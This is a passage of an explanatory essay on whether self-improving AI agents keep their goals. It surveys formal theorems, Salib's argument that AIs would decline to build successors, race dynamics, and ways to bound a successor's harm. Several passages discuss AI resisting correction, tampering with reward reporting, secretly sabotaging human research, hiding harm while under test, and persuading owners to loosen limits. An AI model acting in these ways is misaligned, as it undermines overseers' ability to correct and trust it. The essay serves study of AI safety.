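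This target suits prompts, because the agent can replace a bad prompt in the next round, but it doesn't suit goals. Even if only 1 in 100 accepted successors is unfaithful, no one may have a chance to reject any successor after that one.

These methods also measure only a score on a set of tasks. Moser and colleagues prove that a chain of updates can raise this score and lower the agent's true performance at every step. For example, each update to a puzzle solver might memorise the answer to one more practice puzzle but lose the ability to solve ten puzzles outside the practice set. After 100 updates, the solver gets 100 more practice puzzles right but 1,000 more of the others wrong. Better statistics would not help, since every measurement on the practice puzzles is correct.

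### Whether a rational agent keeps its goals

The 99 percent figure above is invented. Two theorems suggest that the risk at each step is zero for an ideal agent that rewrites itself.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) considers an agent that chooses both an action and the program it will run next at every step. It picks the pair with the highest expected utility under its current utility function. Hibbard proves that this agent always keeps its current program. After any later observation, that program would pick the best available action and next program, so no other program could do better.

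Hibbard assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that its environment cannot read or alter its program, and that it switches programs only for a strict gain. He adds that nobody can guarantee how a physical agent will behave, because it may make a mistake or fail to stop other agents from corrupting it.

Everitt and colleagues removed the assumption about strict gains, which matters because an agent that is indifferent between two programs might switch for no reason. They proved that even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily, every program it switches to will still choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function. As in the chess program example, the theorem requires the agent to judge the future by its present utility function and foresee how a rewrite will change its later choices. The agent must also choose optimally from the start, and neither its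 utility function nor its beliefs about the world may depend on which rewrites it has made.

The agent assigns a nonzero probability to every possible observation, so a program that would act badly after even one of them has a lower expected utility. An optimal agent will not choose such a program. It may still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code that does the same thing.

"Harmless" here means harmless by the original utility function. If the designers got that function wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the agent to keep learning what they want, it may rewrite itself to stop. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself. A chess program that meets all the conditions will not replace its utility function with a constant, but it might tamper with the program that runs the board to make it report a win.

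Both theorems also assume that the agent has a single, definite utility function. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI as a mixture of drives that may conflict. Such an AI will correct what it regards as flaws, using whichever drives govern it while it reflects. It might replace something like curiosity with a cold calculation of what a piece of information is worth. If trained networks are like this, a builder cannot use either theorem to predict which goals will remain after a network has reflected on itself.

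### Agents that make small mistakes

It would be reassuring if an agent that chose almost optimally kept almost all of its original performance. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that it might not. In their model, the agent can earn between 0 and 1 at each step, and a reward one step later counts for only γ times as much, where γ is below 1. If the agent's choices at the start fall short of the best possible value by at most ε, its expected loss from step *t* onward, measured at step *t*, can be as large as

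$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The second term is the most that any agent could earn from that point on, which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Suppose ε is 0.01. At the start, rewards from step 67 onward are discounted so heavily that losing all of them lowers the total by less than 0.01. The agent might therefore switch to a program that does well for 66 steps and then earns nothing, and its choice would still be within ε of optimal. An agent that could not rewrite itself, and was equally close to optimal at every step, would choose again at step 67 and lose at most 0.01.

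Other imperfections do not grow in this way. If an agent chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too little patience, being able to rewrite itself does not make its worst case worse. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the utility function lowers the agent's discounted utility by at most 0.2 out of 10, at any step.

The exponential growth comes from discounting, and by the agent's own discounted measure it has lost almost nothing. The loss matters to people who care about step 67 for its own sake and discounted the future only to make the calculation manageable, which Tětek and colleagues think is the likely reason for discounting. Their result is a worst case, for an agent that can make any rewrite at any time and that nobody corrects. They do not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate like this, but the result gives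 a builder good reason to ask how a successor will perform at late steps instead of relying on a single discounted total.

### Salib's argument that AIs would decline

An AI that can improve itself also has to decide whether to build a successor it can't fully check. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that it probably would improve itself, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib, by contrast, argues that a more capable system with other goals threatens the AI that makes it, much as it threatens people, and that copying the goal function doesn't remove the threat. Salib concludes that an AI that understood this would wait until it could align the result with its own goals.

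Whether the agent waits therefore depends on its ability to improve itself, see the risk, and align the improved version. Salib considers the orders in which these abilities could appear and gives a first estimate of the danger each order poses to people.

| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improving, seeing the risk, aligning | It improves itself until it sees the risk, then pauses until it can align the result. | Moderate |
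| Improving, aligning, seeing the risk | It improves itself at once and never pauses. | High |
| Seeing the risk, then the other two in either order | It waits until it can both improve itself and align the result. | Low |
| Aligning, then the other two in either order | It improves itself as soon as it can. | High |

He expects easier abilities to appear first. An AI only has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones to see the risk. It must know this and also be good at machine learning research to improve itself deliberately. Alignment looks even harder, because faithful systems seem to be a small fraction of possible capable systems. Among people, too, almost anyone can follow the argument about risk, a few can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

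AIs will therefore probably learn to see the risk first, then to improve themselves, and then to align the improved systems. Salib predicts that progress will level off near human ability, at least if AIs get to decide, which would give people time to solve alignment first. He is not very worried about AIs learning alignment earlier, because that is likely only if alignment is easy, in which case people should soon solve it too.

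That last step may fail if aligning a successor is easier for an AI than for people. A commenter on the forum post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* gives a reason to think so. An AI capable of top-level research will come from the best training method then available, so that method already works for systems like it. The AI could also run and study its own program and the process that created it, which no human researcher can do with a brain.

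An AI may also see the risk in building a successor and still take it. With the payoffs above, an AI that is 95 percent sure of its successor's goals should go ahead. Some improvements, such as faster processors, better tools or short-lived copies, also carry little risk of changing an AI's goals. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively safe, although he thinks a large increase in speed might change an AI's priorities. An AI that avoided only the riskiest changes might still become far more capable than people.

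Another commenter reports a tabletop exercise in which people played AIs that all had goals conflicting with their makers'. The AIs refused to improve themselves because they doubted they could control the result. This shows that people playing AIs find Salib's reasoning natural, but it is weak evidence about what trained systems would do.

### Competition, makers and indifferent agents

Competition can make a reckless choice rational. Suppose that if the builder waits, there is a 50 percent chance that a rival deploys an unfaithful successor and causes the same loss of 1,000. The expected value of waiting is then −495. If deploying first would stop the rival, the builder should prefer to deploy once it is 46 percent sure that its own successor is faithful. Two builders that are each 60 percent sure would both rather deploy first, with an expected value of −340, even though each would have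 had 10 if neither had deployed.

Salib thinks AIs might escape this trap more easily than people. They could show each other their code, an AI could infer what an exact copy of itself will do, and at first there might be only a few of them. But he acknowledges that another AI would have to understand the code, which may be very hard with trained networks. A further comment on the forum post points out that an AI could reason, as companies do, that refusing is pointless because another company's AI will go ahead. Training for productivity might even favour AIs that wrongly believe their successors will be aligned.

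An AI's refusal may also make no difference, because its makers can make the improvements themselves. The forum post concedes that a company can punish refusals or keep trying until it gets a cooperative model. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say that their leading models have already contributed to their own development. In that arrangement the company decides whether to build the next model, so the old model's interest in its goals protects people only if the model can act on it. Salib suggests that AIs might secretly corrupt data or add bugs to hold back human research. He presents this as possibly good for humanity, but companies test their models for this kind of sabotage, and a model willing to do it could do it for worse reasons.

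Not every agent cares about keeping its goals. Even if 99 out of 100 agents decline to build a successor, the remaining one may build it. An agent whose task is to speed up training code may do so without considering what the code will train.

Some researchers are trying to make AI goals easier to change. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that any goal that doesn't include its own preservation can be converted into one under which the agent accepts updates. Under a further condition, the agent can otherwise act as it would have under the old goal. This addresses a problem that Everitt and colleagues left open, since their ideal agent resists correction. But an agent that accepts changes to its goals lacks the motive for caution that Salib relies on, so the people who make the changes would have to be cautious instead.

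### Three middle courses

A builder that can't reach 92 percent can still divide a large step into smaller ones, prove a property of a small part of the successor and test the rest, or restrict what the successor may do.

One approach is to take small steps between similar agents. An agent that can do three months of research unaided might build one that can do six months, which would then build one that can do a year. Each builder understands its successor fairly well, and most of the old tests still apply. But this approach takes more steps, and ten steps with a 1 percent risk each are about as dangerous as one step with a 10 percent risk. Dividing a step into ten therefore helps only if the risk per step falls by more than a factor of ten. That could happen if the risk comes mainly from the gap in ability, because a successor only slightly more capable than its builder would find it hard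 to fool the builder.

Gradual drift is still possible, because each version may closely resemble the one before while the last has little in common with the first. The builder can keep the first version as a standard, but it will become less and less able to judge its successors. Small steps also fail if the first agent is already hiding other goals, because it might approve a successor that shares them, and comparing each later version with the one before would reveal no change.

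A builder could prove something about a small part of the successor and test the rest. Even if it cannot prove anything useful about a large network, it may be able to prove that a short program controls everything the network does. For the register puzzles, this program could be a counter that stops the successor after ten answers until somebody has inspected the builder's bank account. The successor could then lose at most $10,000 between inspections, whatever its goals are.

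The proof reduces the loss if the successor is unfaithful, but doesn't make it more likely to be faithful. If the proof limits that loss to 50 instead of 1,000, the required confidence in the successor falls from 92 to 40 percent, which tests may well provide. The builder should use the proof to guard against losses it could not survive and the tests to guard against ordinary mistakes.

The model used in the proof may omit a channel, as OpenAI's tests of its isolated environment did in July 2026. The proof also does not rule out harm within the stated limit, and a successor that recognises tests can avoid causing that harm until the tests are over.

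**Limits on what the successor may do.** *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes an agent with five layers of goals, from a fixed set of safety rules at the top to the current task at the bottom. A lower layer may narrow a higher one but never override it. The agent may adopt a new goal on its own only if the goal stays within the existing ones, adds no permissions, has a measurable result, has a limit on time or budget, and is reversible. The owner must approve any change to the agent's mission or to how independently it may act.

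Reversibility is the most valuable of these conditions and the hardest to guarantee. Restoring the old code does not undo what the new code did in the meantime, and a single wrong pair in the registers costs 1,000 dollars. Limits also make a faithful successor less useful. If they cap the worst loss at 50 but reduce the successor's value from 100 to 40, the builder has to be 67 percent sure that it is faithful, compared with 40 percent if the same cap left its value at 100.

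A more capable successor may also find a way around the limits or persuade its owner to relax them. Even without persuasion, the owner will be tempted to relax them after a year of good work, especially if competitors restrict their agents less. The owner would then be relying on that year as a test of the successor's goals, which a patient successor with other goals would also pass.
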